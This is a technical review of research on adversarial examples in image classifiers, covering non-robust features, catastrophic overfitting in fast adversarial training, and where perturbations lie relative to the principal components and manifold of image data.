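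Nakkiran objected that other perturbations fool a network just as well and contain nothing to learn from. To find them, he trained ten more networks for the same task from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack moved the image towards the target class for the attacked network and towards the correct class for the other ten. Within a max-norm limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on the original network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the resulting images also fooled a newly trained network into predicting the target. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

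When Nakkiran built a fixed-target set from these perturbations, the new network scored 2.5% against the true labels and 75.9% against the shifted ones, so it had learned only the visible objects. The labels again matched the original network's predictions, but the new network did not recover what the original had learned, which counts against the simplest form of the distillation argument. The result also shows that an image can have both kinds of adversarial perturbation, and that the attack method determines which kind a researcher finds.

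In a second example from Nakkiran, the data contain no non-robust features under any definition that depends only on the data's geometry. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. An 18-layer network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and its predictions changed for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

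Engstrom and colleagues accept both examples, but reply that fixing flaws such as overfitting will not remove the problem as long as other adversarial examples come from useful features. They also think Nakkiran's result supports their account, because the perturbations that did not transfer to other networks were also the ones a network could not learn from. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five types of network on the same fixed-target set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from that set.

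### Separating features from bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* turns this link between transfer and learning into a measure. For each network under attack, the study trains four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights, and averages their outputs. A perturbation that uses features of the data should change this average, whereas one that exploits a quirk of a single network should not. The measure is

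JS_Δ is the distance between the average outputs for x and x + δ, divided by the typical distance for two clean images, one from each of the two classes.

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two sets of class probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Suppose an attack causes a bird image to be classified as a cat and shifts the average output by 0.04, while birds and cats typically differ by 0.8. JS_Δ is then 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and the attack has barely changed the features that the networks share. A value near 1 means that the other networks' outputs change about as much as they do between a real bird and a real cat. The study calls adversarial examples with values near zero adversarial bugs.

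The shares below are percentages of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, using targeted PGD with a max-norm budget. There is no sharp boundary between bugs and features, so the study reports three thresholds:

| Training | Budget | Accuracy under attack | JS_Δ below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
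| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 3/255 | 42.2% | 8.3% | 27.8% | 40.3% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 8/255 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |

Against a network with standard training, the weakest attacks mostly find bugs, while attacks at 8/255 almost always use shared features. Bugs still exist at 8/255 for nearly every image, as Nakkiran found by searching for them. But PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the prediction has changed, and with enough budget it eventually changes the features the networks share.

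Two further results suggest that the measure separates different weaknesses. Under the same small rotations, crops and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to the correct answer. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights at which small changes barely raise the loss, protected against bugs without making the features more robust. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks with values below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%. The average max-norm perturbation needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

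The measure also has a weakness, because transfer between networks does not prove that a feature is useful. If all five networks learn from the same images, they can pick up the same sampling errors. In the Gaussian problem, an error in the estimated mean gave weight to the useless value x₃, and every classifier fitted to that sample would share the error. An attack on x₃ would therefore transfer and count as using a useful feature. Training on relabelled images and testing on new ones would expose the mistake, since x₃ does not predict the labels of new images.

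The study also uses JS_Δ to explain why the robust dataset gives so little robustness at 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had taken this low robustness as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network. If the cause were that the network remained open to bugs, most successful attacks on it should have a low JS_Δ, but at 8/255 only 9.6% fall below 0.10. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* concludes that the network has found non-robust features in images meant to contain none, which is possible because a dataset limits which patterns are available but not how the network detects them.

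Li and colleagues found that non-robust features that work well in supervised classification do poorly in self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, while robust features carry over better. They therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is consistent with the relabelling results, where both networks learned by supervised classification, but it indicates that the usefulness of these features depends on the training method as well as the data.

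### Entangled features and the directions of the signal

Springer and colleagues propose that robust and non-robust features overlap, or are entangled. This could explain why non-robust features reappear in a robust dataset, because an image that preserves a whole cat will often preserve its whiskers too. To test for this overlap, they trained networks on random-target and fixed-target sets, where only non-robust features help predict the label. They then tested the networks on images built by matching the representations of a robust network, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks should do no better than chance.

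On CIFAR-10, the random-target network scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on images matched to robust networks with various budgets. The fixed-target network, whose robust features point to the wrong class, scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. The evidence is stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed-target network scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-target scores as a lower bound because the misleading robust features lower them.

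These results support entanglement in whole classifiers, but they do not show that any single unit responds to both a robust and a non-robust pattern. The experiment also relies on the assumption behind the robust dataset, which is that matching one network's representation removes every other useful signal. If matching left some non-robust signal behind, the networks could score above chance without any entanglement.

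Entanglement would make it harder to assign robust and non-robust features to separate directions of the representation, and none of the relabelling experiments does this. They measure the accuracy of a new network but do not compute a covariance of the inputs or representations, either within classes or overall. The 43.7% accuracy on the fixed-target set shows that the perturbations carry predictive signal, but they could lie along the axes where the data vary least, along those where the data vary most, or be spread thinly over hundreds of axes. Distinguishing these cases would require restricting the perturbations to chosen eigenvectors of a stated covariance before relabelling the images, then testing which restricted sets can still train a network to classify ordinary photographs.

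## Features planted in the data and followed through training

Unlike relabeling images, planting features in the data lets researchers know which directions carry the signal. They can then measure how much a network uses each feature and whether an attack moves the input along that feature's direction.

### Strong, sparse features and weak, dense ones

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, used planted features to prove which kind a small network learns first. Each input consists of P patches, like the tiles of a photograph, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. Every class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y, which are unit vectors along separate coordinate axes. A patch contains one of the two, plus Gaussian noise ξ:

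- A robust patch is αu_y + ξ.
- A non-robust patch is βv_y + ξ.

The robust features have strength α, which is much larger than the max-norm budget ε, but few patches contain them. The non-robust features appear in most patches, with strength β slightly below ε. Li and Li assume that the sum of β³ over the non-robust patches is much larger than the sum of α³ over the robust ones. In a photograph of a cat, the ears would fill a few robust patches, while most other patches would contain textures that look like noise to a person.

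The network is a two-layer convolutional network, which compares the same filters (weight vectors) with every patch. It passes each result through an activation function and adds up the outputs to get a score for each class. The activation is zero for negative values, grows with the cube of small positive values and is linear for larger ones. During training, each filter for class y comes to look like

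w ≈ A u_y + B v_y,

so A measures how much of the robust feature the filter has learned, and B how much of the non-robust one. Filters that use only u_y and filters that use only v_y can both fit the training data almost perfectly. Which of these solutions the network reaches therefore depends on the training.

Li and Li illustrate the theory with a simulation of two classes and 16 patches, one robust with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust with β = 1. Standard training then favours the dense feature for the following reasons:

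1. The filters start with small random weights, so every activation is in its cubic range.
2. The slope of a cube is a square, so each update to A is proportional to A² times the sum of α³, and each update to B to B² times the sum of β³. In the simulation, these are 8A² and 15B².
3. Each coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, so a small difference in rates soon becomes a large lead. If both start at 0.01 and follow this rule exactly, A is still only about 0.02 when B reaches 1.
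4. Once B is large enough to classify the training data, the gradient of the loss approaches zero and A almost stops growing.

The trained network is accurate on clean data but fails when an attacker adds −βv_y + εv_y′ to every non-robust patch, where y′ is a wrong class. This replaces the correct class's weak feature with the wrong class's. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, each of the fifteen patches changes from having the correct class's feature at strength 1 to having the wrong class's at strength 1.2. The perturbation depends on the data and not on the network's weights, which could help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

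These directions are vulnerable but not collapsed. The noise has the same variance in every direction, so the within-class variance of the inputs is no smaller along v_y than along an axis with no feature. The attack works because β is smaller than ε. The theorems do not address the covariance of the representations.

### How adversarial training reverses the balance

In the theory, adversarial training uses a one-step attack whose size grows with the gradient until it reaches the budget ε. At first the filters have learned little, so the attack is weak and B grows as it does in standard training. Once B is large enough, the attack reaches the budget and, because ε exceeds β, can cancel the non-robust feature completely. B then stops growing.

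The same attack weakens the robust feature but cannot remove it. In the simulation, at least 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4 of the feature's strength remains. The update to A depends on the cube of that, so A keeps growing at 6.4% or more of its former rate. A overtook B after about 150 of 1,000 iterations. Clean accuracy was already perfect by then, and accuracy under PGD was still zero but began to rise.

The simulation does not satisfy the theorem's condition that α is much larger than ε. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 could add the wrong class's robust feature to all 16 patches. In a network that treats both classes alike, this would outweigh the one real patch of strength 2. The rise in accuracy under PGD therefore does not show that the simulated network withstands every attack within the budget.

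### Checks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For real images, Li and Li used the representation matching method of Ilyas and colleagues. They matched one set of images to an adversarially trained network to test for robust features, and another to a network with standard training to test for non-robust features. They then measured how well newly trained networks classified each set.

| Dataset and training | Clean images | Under attack | Non-robust-feature images | Robust-feature images |
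|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

Results on all three datasets shift in the predicted direction, but the contrast is less sharp than the theory predicts. In theory, standard training learns almost nothing of the robust features, yet with standard training the CIFAR-10 network classified 61.3% of the robust-feature images correctly. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 mostly suppressed non-robust features, lowering accuracy on the non-robust-feature images by about 81 points while raising accuracy on the robust-feature images by only 6.6 points.

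Li and Li also made targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 by perturbing an image so that its representation in a reference network moved towards that of an image from the target class. They then tested the perturbed images on other networks. When the reference network had standard training, another network with standard training classified perturbed dogs as cats 80.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% when the reference network was adversarially trained. For an adversarially trained test network, the rates were 15.2% with the standard reference and 26.0% with the adversarially trained one. However, the 9.6% is weak evidence about robust features, because adversarial training makes the reference network's representation hard to move.

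*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) later extended this framework to explain why a highly robust teacher network can fail to make a student network robust. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, planted 30 features of amplitude 6.0 and 70 of amplitude 0.2 in a toy network that reconstructs its input from fewer dimensions. Adversarial training dropped all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. The design made this outcome likely, because the attack budget was roughly five or more times the largest value a weak feature could take.

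An alternative theory by Allen-Zhu and Li attributes adversarial vulnerability to the network's weights. As *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarises it, each filter learns one feature strongly but also picks up small amounts of many others. This dense mixture makes the network vulnerable even if the data contain no separate set of non-robust features.

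### Inducing catastrophic overfitting with planted patterns

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because it computes several gradients for every batch of images. Training with the fast gradient sign method needs only one attack step, but it can end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still classifying one-step adversarial images correctly.

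Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused this collapse deliberately. They gave each class its own pattern v(y) and added it to every image of that class:

x̃ = x + βv(y).

The patterns are coarse arrangements of light and dark regions. Their values are all +1 or −1, so β is the size of the change to each pixel value. The researchers trained 18-layer networks on the modified CIFAR-10 images with one-step attacks. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images did not collapse, but with the patterns added the result depended on β:

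- With β far below ε, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as before.
- With β far above ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- With β close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

Their main experiment used patterns of strength β = 8/255, slightly stronger than the attack at ε = 6/255. This did not guarantee robustness, because the original photographs also vary along the patterns. For a simplified problem with two classes and a Euclidean attack budget, the researchers proved that a linear classifier using only the pattern withstands attacks of size up to β − γ, where γ is the largest component that any original image can have along the pattern.

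Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features the networks used by showing them images with the correct patterns, images without patterns and images with the patterns of other classes. Networks with standard training had almost perfect accuracy with the correct patterns, chance accuracy without patterns and close to zero accuracy with the wrong patterns, so they relied on the patterns alone. Networks trained with PGD used both the patterns and the photographs. The network with one-step training also used both until about the eighth epoch. Its robust accuracy then fell to zero, and its accuracy dropped on images without patterns and on those with the wrong patterns, which means it now relied on the patterns.

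The researchers also measured the cosine between each one-step perturbation δ and the pattern of the image's class,

δ·v(y) / (‖δ‖₂‖v(y)‖₂).

The absolute value of the cosine between a perturbation and a pattern is 1 when the two lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Before the collapse, the perturbations were clearly aligned with the patterns. Afterwards, the alignment quickly fell to that of two random vectors, whose cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero in 3,072 dimensions. The perturbations also changed from coarse patterns to fine, noisy ones. PGD perturbations stopped resembling the patterns too, although PGD still fooled the network.

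### Why a network can use a feature that attacks do not follow

A one-step attack follows the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to tiny changes, but whether a network relies on a pattern depends on what happens when the whole pattern changes. The two can differ greatly if the loss is strongly curved. Suppose a classifier computes the score 5s + 0.1 sin(1000t), where s is the strength of a pattern, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sine term can never change the score by more than 0.2, so the classifier relies on s. At t = 0, the slope is 5 along s and 100 along t. A Euclidean step of 0.1 against s would lower the score by 0.5, but the gradient points almost entirely along t and has a cosine of only 0.05 with the pattern's direction.

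Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found high curvature of this kind in the collapsed network. They measured how fast the gradient changes in the direction of greatest curvature and averaged this over 100 training images. The average was 100 times as high after one-step training as after PGD training.

A network may therefore use a feature even if adversarial perturbations do not align with it. Testing whether it does requires changing or removing the feature and checking whether the predictions change, as the researchers did by swapping the patterns. Similarly, a network may depend on a collapsed direction even if perturbations align with it no more than with other directions.

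### The role of variance along the patterns

Adding the same pattern to every image of a class changes the class mean but not the within-class covariance of the inputs. Photographs vary considerably along coarse patterns like these, so the planted directions were not collapsed. As a control, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues created a collapsed version by removing each photograph's own component along the patterns before adding βv(y), which left no within-class variance along them. Training on this version did not lead to catastrophic overfitting at any combination of β and ε they tried, and the curvature stayed low.

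The Gaussian problem helps explain why removing this variance did not make the patterns dangerous. For a classifier that uses a single coordinate, reducing the variance raises accuracy under attack if the class means lie further than ε from the boundary, and lowers it if they lie closer. In the control, the photographs no longer added variance to the patterns, so patterns stronger than the attack budget ε were enough for robust classification. When the pattern strength β was below ε, the network ignored the patterns.

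The researchers attribute the collapse to a shortcut. They propose that the network becomes more curved as it combines the patterns with harder features of the photographs, which makes the one-step attack ineffective. Without effective attacks, the network can go back to using only the easy patterns. The control supports the claim that combining the features increases curvature, because curvature stayed low when the two kinds of feature did not interact.

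The features that cause the collapse in ordinary photographs are less clear. Random patterns also induced it, as did coarse patterns in other image datasets. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255, removing fine detail from the images prevented the collapse and raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%. The same filter did not help at 16/255, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

### Later accounts of the collapse

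Two studies found that the network loses features it had learned. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's representations to recognise the original photographs. The classifiers' accuracy fell after the collapse but kept rising with PGD training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that its measure of features shared between classes also dropped sharply, and concluded that the network had lost these features almost completely.

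In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network every 100 batches to follow the collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Along a straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about 70% or more.

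Pan concludes that the weights drift sideways without finding a better solution, which seems to conflict with the shortcut explanation. But he also reports that the drift in plain one-step training has a persistent bias strong enough to eventually pull the average along. The two accounts are compatible if the easy features cause this bias, though Pan's experiments do not test that.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether perturbations from a collapsed network are meaningless. They found that perturbations for different classes were clearly separated before the collapse and overlapped afterwards. Yet the collapsed networks classified one-step adversarial training images at least as accurately as clean ones. They argue that the perturbations contain a weak signal of the correct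 class, which the network has learned to recognise. If so, a perturbation can be unrelated to every planted pattern and still help the network predict the label.

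## Where perturbations lie among the principal components of images

In the planted-feature experiments, researchers knew which direction to compare each perturbation with. Ordinary photographs have no known direction of this kind, but their principal components provide a complete set of axes, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. These components come from the total, centred covariance of clean input images, not the covariance of representations.

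### Three ways to read a projection

The 3,072 principal components p₁, p₂, … of the CIFAR-10 training images are the unit eigenvectors of this covariance, in order of decreasing variance. The coefficient of a perturbation δ on component j is β_j = p_j·δ. The squared coefficients add up to ‖δ‖₂², so β_j²/‖δ‖₂² is the share of the perturbation in that component. A random vector with no preferred direction has an average share of 1/3,072, or 0.033%, in each component.

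In the following invented example, 30 components hold most of the variance and 2,442 hold almost none:

| Components | Share of image variance | Share of perturbation | Share per component, as a multiple of a random vector's | Share of perturbation divided by share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 70% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| Next 600 | 29% | 39% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Last 2,442 | 1% | 60% | 0.75 | 60 |

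Most of this perturbation's squared length lies in the last group, but the middle group has the most per component. Relative to the natural variance of images, the perturbation is largest in the last group, at more than 4,000 times its value in the top group. A random vector would have 79% of its squared length in the last group, so this perturbation has slightly less there than chance would give. Comparison with a random vector shows which directions are overrepresented in an attack, while comparison with natural variance shows how unusual the attacked image is.

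### Middle and low components in twelve classifiers

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, made such a projection for twelve small image classifiers from a public challenge on predicting how well networks perform on new images. The twelve were the best, median and worst networks in each of four tasks: CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, CIFAR-10 without it, SVHN (house numbers), and CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10). For 10,000 images per network, Mouton used a variant of DeepFool to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the estimated boundary. The perturbation is the difference between that point and the image.

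Mouton divided the components into three groups, which hold about 70%, 29% and 1% of the image variance:

- The top components contained less than about 1% of the perturbation.
- The middle components had the largest individual shares, with sharp spikes at some of them.
- The lowest components had small individual shares but together contained between 40% and 80%.

Mouton concludes that perturbations do not follow the directions of highest variance. The small share in the top group is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the group contains few components. If it has 30, a random vector would also have a share of about 1% there. The peak in the middle is more informative. The average share per component is always 1/3,072, the same as for a random vector, so the middle components must be above that level and the typical low-variance component below it. These attacks therefore perturb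 the most collapsed input directions less than a random vector would, although they still move the image very far along those directions relative to its natural variation.

The exact percentages depend on the formula. Mouton divided each perturbation's coefficients by the largest one, then summed their absolute values instead of their squares, which gives many small coefficients more weight. For example, with one coefficient of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the small ones make up half of the squared length but 91% of the absolute sum. With squares, the share of the lowest components would probably fall below 40–80%.

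The three networks for each task had similar profiles, except for some of the worst performers. Mouton links this to how adversarial examples transfer between networks. Similar profiles are consistent with transfer but do not prove it, because two perturbations can have the same share in every component and still be at right angles.

A further experiment restricted the search to ten consecutive components at a time, in two of the challenge's tasks. Beyond component 1,000, the search had difficulty finding boundary points within the permitted range, and the measured distances grew. Reaching the boundary using only ten directions with hardly any variance therefore takes a longer perturbation. An attacker who can use all the low-variance directions at once needs a shorter one, because many weak effects add up. If the score had the same slope along 2,400 such directions, using all of them would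 require a perturbation about 15 times shorter than using ten.

Earlier work fits these results. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, computed the covariance of PGD, fast-gradient and DeepFool perturbations over the CIFAR-10 test set. Correlations between pixels fell much faster with distance in the perturbations than in the photographs. Photographs vary most in smooth patterns that span the whole image, so if perturbations have only short-range correlations, more of their length must lie in the finer patterns, where photographs vary less.

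### Leaving the data manifold

Many researchers describe the same observation in terms of a manifold, a low-dimensional curved surface on or near which natural images lie. An on-manifold perturbation moves along this surface, and an off-manifold one leaves it. A perturbation can leave the manifold without moving in a collapsed direction. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance along both axes of the plane, so neither axis is collapsed, but a step towards the centre still leaves the circle.

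The converse also fails. Mouton describes two classes that differ only in one coordinate, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. All other coordinates are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but its variance is 1, compared with 100 for the others, so it is the last principal component. The shortest perturbation to the boundary is along this coordinate and leads directly to the other class.

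Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, analysed what happens when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input. The number of pixel values is the ambient dimension D, and the number of independent ways in which images vary locally is the intrinsic dimension d. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, while three estimates of d gave 9, 28 and 32. (The dimension of the region that a network assigns to one class is a separate quantity.) In their model, an observed input is

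x̃ = Mx + ζ + ω.

The signal x has d dimensions, and M maps it into the larger space without changing distances. The shift ζ is random but the same for every member of a cluster, and ω is a small amount of noise. On-manifold directions are those that M can produce, and off-manifold directions are perpendicular to them.

The theorem concerns two-layer networks trained to convergence on k clusters whose means are nearly at right angles. It gives perturbations that change the prediction with high probability, with sizes of at most the following order:

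| Perturbation | Euclidean norm | Max norm |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | d / (c√(kgτ²)) | d√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) |
| On-manifold | √d / (c√(k(2 + τ²))) | (√d + τ√(2 log 2d)) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

Here g = D − d is the gap, τ² is the variance of each coordinate of the shift, and c is the fraction of clusters in the smaller class. Under the assumptions, τ² is at most of order d/D. When τ² is of this order and D grows with d fixed, only the off-manifold bound goes to zero in the max norm. In the Euclidean norm, both bounds end up of the same order, and the on-manifold bound is lower if the shifts are smaller.

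The theorem therefore does not show that leaving the manifold is always easier. The sizes are upper bounds, so smaller perturbations of either kind may exist. Part of the max-norm result comes from the norm itself, because a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 changes each value by 0.036 when spread evenly over 784 values, but by only 0.0018 when spread over 307,200. When Haldar and colleagues simulated a manifold with directions spread over all coordinates, the max norm of the on-manifold perturbation also fell towards zero. Image manifolds probably resemble that simulated manifold more than one confined to a few pixels.

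The off-manifold attack in the proof moves along the sum of the clusters' off-manifold shifts, each multiplied by its cluster's label. All images from a cluster, including new ones, have the same shift, so they vary along this direction only through noise, and the direction predicts the labels of new images. It is therefore a collapsed, off-manifold direction and also a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. Without the shifts and noise, the off-manifold weights would be zero at convergence. Haldar and colleagues note that an earlier theory by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) covers that case, and that the vulnerability there comes from random starting weights that remain when training stops early.

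To widen the gap in real data, Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits. Enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 34 by 34 pixels adds 372 constant values with no information about the digit. With wider borders, convolutional networks became easier to attack under both norms, and the Euclidean size of the perturbation needed levelled off, as the theory predicts. In the two-layer model, the formula for the final weights gives every grey pixel a weight equal to half the unit's bias (the constant the unit adds to its sum), and an attacker can exploit this weight. So completely collapsed input directions can make a network more vulnerable even if they contain no useful feature, like the value x₃ in the Gaussian problem.

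Their test with photographs is harder to interpret. Networks that distinguished dogs from churches became more vulnerable to max-norm attacks as the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels, while the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30. But the number of pixels rose 25-fold, so the same max-norm budget allowed a perturbation five times as long in the Euclidean norm. The longer perturbation could account for some or all of the added vulnerability.

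### Low-rank perturbations

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, report that adversarial perturbations are low-rank. Their theoretical argument starts from the formula that maps a feature direction back to the input. To first order, the shortest perturbation lies along the difference between two rows of the Jacobian of the class scores. For a ten-class network, these perturbations of a given image therefore span at most ten dimensions.

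That space differs from image to image because the Jacobian does, so perturbations across a whole dataset can still cover many directions. The argument also applies less well to PGD under a max-norm budget, because the vector of a gradient's signs may lie outside that space.

Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and computed its singular values before and after an attack. They used 1,000 images, two attacks and several networks. The relative changes in singular values were close to zero in about 70% of cases on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They also rebuilt perturbations using only the top 20% of each one's singular values. The rebuilt perturbations had a median Euclidean length of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the original attack. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably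 enlarged the rebuilt ones until they worked again.

Rank in this sense describes how pixels are arranged within one image, not how much photographs vary in that direction. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels has rank one, because every row is the first row or its negative. It is also among the finest patterns an image can contain, so photographs hardly vary along it. A smooth change from dark to light across the image also has rank one, but photographs vary a great deal along such patterns. A low-rank perturbation can therefore lie in the principal components with the most variance or in those with the least.

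Two other papers concern the covariance across images of gradients or representation shifts, not of the data itself. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations (2022)* explains why the leading eigenvectors of a classifier's input-gradient covariance span a space containing perturbations that fool it. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks (2024)* measured how perturbations shift representations inside networks. Depending on the network and attack, between 0.3% and 11.5% of a layer's components accounted for half of the variance of these shifts, and between 7.6% and 58.3% accounted for 90%. The results mean that attacks on different images share directions, which may or may not be collapsed for clean images.

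### On- and off-manifold examples by layer

*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) extends the distinction between on- and off-manifold examples to the layers of a network. An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), describes the measurement. For each layer, they took the leading eigenvectors of the total covariance of clean, normalised activations, keeping just enough to reconstruct those activations to a set accuracy. An attacked input counts as off-manifold at that layer if these eigenvectors reconstruct its activations poorly.

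Attacked inputs were furthest off the manifold in the early layers of three vision networks on CIFAR-10 and three language models that generate text. In BERT and RoBERTa, language models that encode text for tasks such as classification, the distance was greatest in the late layers. Layers with a low intrinsic dimension relative to their width generally had more off-manifold examples.

Altinisik and colleagues use this pattern to explain why adversarial training affects the vision networks and encoder models differently. They argue that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold examples improves accuracy on new data. Adversarial training normally perturbs the first layer, which produces mostly off-manifold examples in the vision networks and mostly on-manifold examples in the encoder models. On CIFAR-10, it raises the vision networks' robustness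 by about 40 points and lowers their accuracy by about 8 points. On a news classification task, it raises the encoder models' robustness by about 10 points and their accuracy by 1 point. When Altinisik and colleagues instead perturbed the encoder models' last layer, where the intrinsic dimension is lowest, robustness improved further.

The intervention supports the practical advice more than the explanation, because moving the attack to another layer changes its strength as well as its direction. The reconstruction error also needs a random baseline. If 30 of 3,072 directions represent the manifold, 99% of a random change lies outside them, so a large error does not by itself show that an attack lies in collapsed directions more than a random change would.

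*Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness (2018)* found that clean and adversarial images looked alike along the first ten or so principal components of an intermediate layer, and differed along components that account for little variance. This paper, too, describes where the shift becomes visible but does not test whether the network's errors depend on those components.

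### Noise of matched energy

One way to separate the direction of a change from its size is to compare changes of equal length. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, did this with random noise on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scaled four kinds of noise to the same Euclidean length before clipping the pixels to their permitted range:

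- Pixel noise changes every pixel independently.
- Row noise and column noise add one random pattern across all the columns or rows of the image.
- Singular-value noise changes only the image's singular values, and so keeps the directions already present in its pixel matrix.

Singular-value noise harmed accuracy, confidence and margins much less than the others did. The researchers had predicted this from a theorem about batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales activations using the other examples in a batch. They constructed deep networks in which batch normalisation amplifies the difference between a rank-deficient matrix and a nearby full-rank one until an exponentially small change in the input flips the prediction. In their simulations, the differences between randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs did not grow this way.

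Rank alone does not explain the results. Row and column noise barely raised the effective rank of the images, and sometimes lowered it, yet did about as much damage as noise that raised it strongly. The harmful noise is better described as introducing patterns that the image did not contain. On MNIST, the types of noise also differ in a simpler way. Singular-value noise leaves empty rows of a digit image empty, whereas the other types put marks on the background, where training images have none.

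The experiments are also only loosely linked to the theorem. The theorem's matrix holds a batch of inputs, one per row, while the experiments use the pixel matrix of a single image. Singular-value noise also does not restrict a perturbation to the dataset's high-variance components, because each image has its own singular directions. The tests show that equal amounts of noise can have very different effects, but they do not use adversarial attacks or the covariance of the data.

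### What the perturbation looks like

A perturbation against a network with standard training usually looks like faint noise, even when the attack targets a particular class. Haldar and colleagues show a handwritten 5 that a network classifies as a 3 after slight changes to the background, though a person still sees a 5. They contrast this example with an on-manifold attack, which changes the digit itself.

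Mouton's restricted searches produced a similar contrast in photographs. The boundary points found by the unrestricted search looked identical to the original images. When the search could use only high-variance components, the changes were obvious. Parts of CIFAR-10 images turned black or changed colour, and a pair of trousers from Fashion-MNIST gained the faint outline of a shoe and was labelled "ankle boot". The distance to the boundary along these components also predicted accuracy on new images much better than the unrestricted distance did.

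Perturbations against adversarially trained networks often resemble the target class even without any such restriction. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) cites Tsipras and colleagues (2018) for this observation. The property is usually called perceptually aligned gradients, because the input gradient that the attack follows also shows patterns that people recognise.

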